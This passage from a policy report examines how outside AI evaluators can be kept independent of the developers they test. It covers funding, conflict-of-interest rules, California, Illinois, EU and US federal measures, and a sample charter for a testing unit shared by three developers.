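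Insurers could also fund auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that an insurer needs an accurate estimate of the risk, because it loses money if the auditor is too lenient. This makes an insurer a better funder than the company under test, at least for ordinary losses such as a data leak. An insurer has less reason to investigate harms that its policies exclude or that would cost more than it could pay out, and these include some of the catastrophes that most worry evaluators.

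### Professional rules

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, bars payment that depends on results, according to Brundage and colleagues. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. They need the freedom to choose their measures, decide how to draw out a model's abilities and define what counts as failure. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication.

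Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers judge it but does not remove it. An evaluator that reports getting 60% of its income from one developer would still have good reason to fear that developer.

Brundage and colleagues would go beyond disclosure. As well as barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, they propose four further rules:

- Audit firms avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue.
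- Firms keep auditing separate from consulting.
- People wait for a set period when moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
- A public register lists auditors' affiliations and financial interests.

Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions to auditor independence rules because there are so few experts. For example, someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. This could become a loophole if the former employee did all the real work and the lead auditor merely approved it. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, since this has improved results in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues leave other cases, such as an auditor who owns a developer's shares through an index fund, to more detailed rules.

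Neither set of rules has legal force. A client can require AEF-1 in a contract, and journalists can ask why an evaluator ignored it, but nobody can remove the evaluator from a register for breaking it. California has now created such a register.

### What the law says

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules for outside evaluators. Most of the rules concern whether the evaluator is competent and free of conflicts, and few affect who hires it.

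| Measure | Status | Ownership and other ties | Who pays | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; using an IVO is voluntary | No operational or management dependence on the company assessed | The company may pay, at market rates and whatever the result | The company, if it wants an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors register by 2029 | No interest likely to impair independence | No payment rule reported | No assignment rule reported |
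| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | No financial interest beyond the fee | The developer, whatever the result | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluators must be independent | Unclear | The developer, if it can find someone qualified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluators need a licence | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

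As far as the published descriptions show, none of these measures stops the company being tested from choosing its evaluator or creates a pooled fund.

#### California

According to CIO Dive, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day in September 2026. SB 813 creates a public designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but does not require developers to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and false statements.

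The rule on dependence could affect Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. Anthropic could lawfully pay Accenture a market rate, but an IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, and Accenture's programmers rely heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code. If Accenture applied for the designation, the agency would have to decide whether using Claude Code every day makes Accenture operationally dependent on Anthropic.

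An IVO has to report once a year on changes in its governance and sources of funding. If a developer bought an IVO the week after it reported, the next report might not be due for almost a year. The agency could avoid this delay by requiring immediate notice of a sale.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The original rule would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but it would also have made a favourable result far more valuable and so increased the pressure on evaluators to give one.

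AB 1405 covers individual conduct more directly. According to CalMatters' summary, auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or conduct an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their place on the register. An earlier version, described in LegiList's *AB 1405*, also covered auditors whom the company had employed in the 12 months before the audit.

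#### Illinois

Of the three states with major frontier AI laws, California, Illinois and New York, only Illinois requires outside audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The law also has rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest and publishing their reports.

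According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the audit concentrates on the part of the law about the developer's own safety framework. A developer could therefore get a good report by fully following a weak framework. The auditor does at least have strong rights to information. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

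McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, says the auditor and the developer cannot have any financial interest in each other beyond the audit fee. If the final law applies this test strictly, a developer could not use an auditor it owned, and Accenture might not qualify to audit Anthropic because of their joint business. But the developer still hires the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

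#### Europe and Washington

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must have independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, if they can find qualified evaluators. That condition is understandable in such a small field, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

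The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that it would create a market for verification and help expertise develop outside the AI companies. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs.

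A market could bring more evaluators into the field, but its effect on independence depends on who buys the evaluations. If developers choose among licensed evaluators, licensing will keep out incompetent ones, but developers could still pick the most lenient of the rest. The department that issues the licences would also have a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for promoting American technology and owns the federal institute that tests AI models.

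The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that members of Congress published in June 2026, would make that institute the main licensing body. Kalkar and colleagues think the body that designates evaluators should not do evaluations, so that it does not have to judge its own competitors or partners. The draft Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Evaluators may be more willing to publish harsh findings if developers cannot sue them. But broad immunity also protects careless work, which is why Brundage and colleagues would limit legal protection to auditors who follow established good practice.

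The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These resemble several of the arrangements above, but no court can enforce the companies' promises. Kalkar and colleagues treat the accord as self-regulation and fear that it will undermine independent verification. The accord could still be useful if the companies publish their auditors' names and terms, because outsiders could then compare those terms with AEF-1.

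### A model charter

Until a law or a pooled fund changes who hires evaluators, companies that share an evaluator will have to rely on contracts. The charter below is for a hypothetical case in which three rival developers, A, B and C, use a testing unit that A owns. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation. The charter cannot stop A from closing the unit, but it would give B and C time to make other plans and the right to enforce its terms through arbitration.

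**Charter of the shared testing unit**

1. *Purpose.* The unit tests the AI systems of A, B and C for severe risks. It owes each of them the same standard of work.
2. *Council.* A, B and C each appoint one member and jointly choose two outsiders. Decisions need three votes, including at least one outsider's. A decides anything this charter leaves open, unless another client refers it to the council.
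3. *Money.* A, B and C pay their shares two years in advance. A guarantees salaries and a stated number of chip-hours each quarter. No payment depends on a result.
4. *Leadership.* A nominates the head of the unit. A may dismiss the head, or cut the staff by more than 10% in a year, only with the council's consent.
5. *Service.* Each client gets at least 25% of the test days, and the head assigns the rest according to risk. Testing starts within 15 working days of a request. The same scoring rules apply to everyone.
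6. *Access.* The unit writes a plan before each test. If a client refuses necessary evidence, an arbitrator decides within ten working days, and the unit reports any gap that remains.
7. *Secrets.* Separate staff handle each client's files, and A's managers cannot open those of B or C. The unit immediately warns all clients about faults in its own tools, and warns any outsider whose systems a test has reached.
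8. *Findings.* Each client's board receives the full report on its systems. The unit publishes a summary within 60 days. Clients may remove only trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details, and the unit states whether the cuts affect its conclusions.
9. *Holds.* The head may delay any client's release for ten working days over a severe risk. That client's chief executive may end the delay by sending written reasons to its board and the council. The unit publishes the yearly number of holds and overrides.
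10. *People.* Testers own no shares in A, B or C. They do not test a company that employed them in the past 12 months, and may not discuss a job with one they are testing.
11. *Checks.* Each year an outside team re-scores a random sample of cases without knowing whose they are. The unit gives the council every client's test days, waiting times and repair rates.
12. *Sale or closure.* A gives 180 days' notice. B and C may leave at once, recover unused fees and have their files deleted before a buyer takes control. All three keep the right to use the unit's existing tests.
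13. *Changes.* A, B and C must all agree to any amendment. The charter expires after three years unless they renew it.
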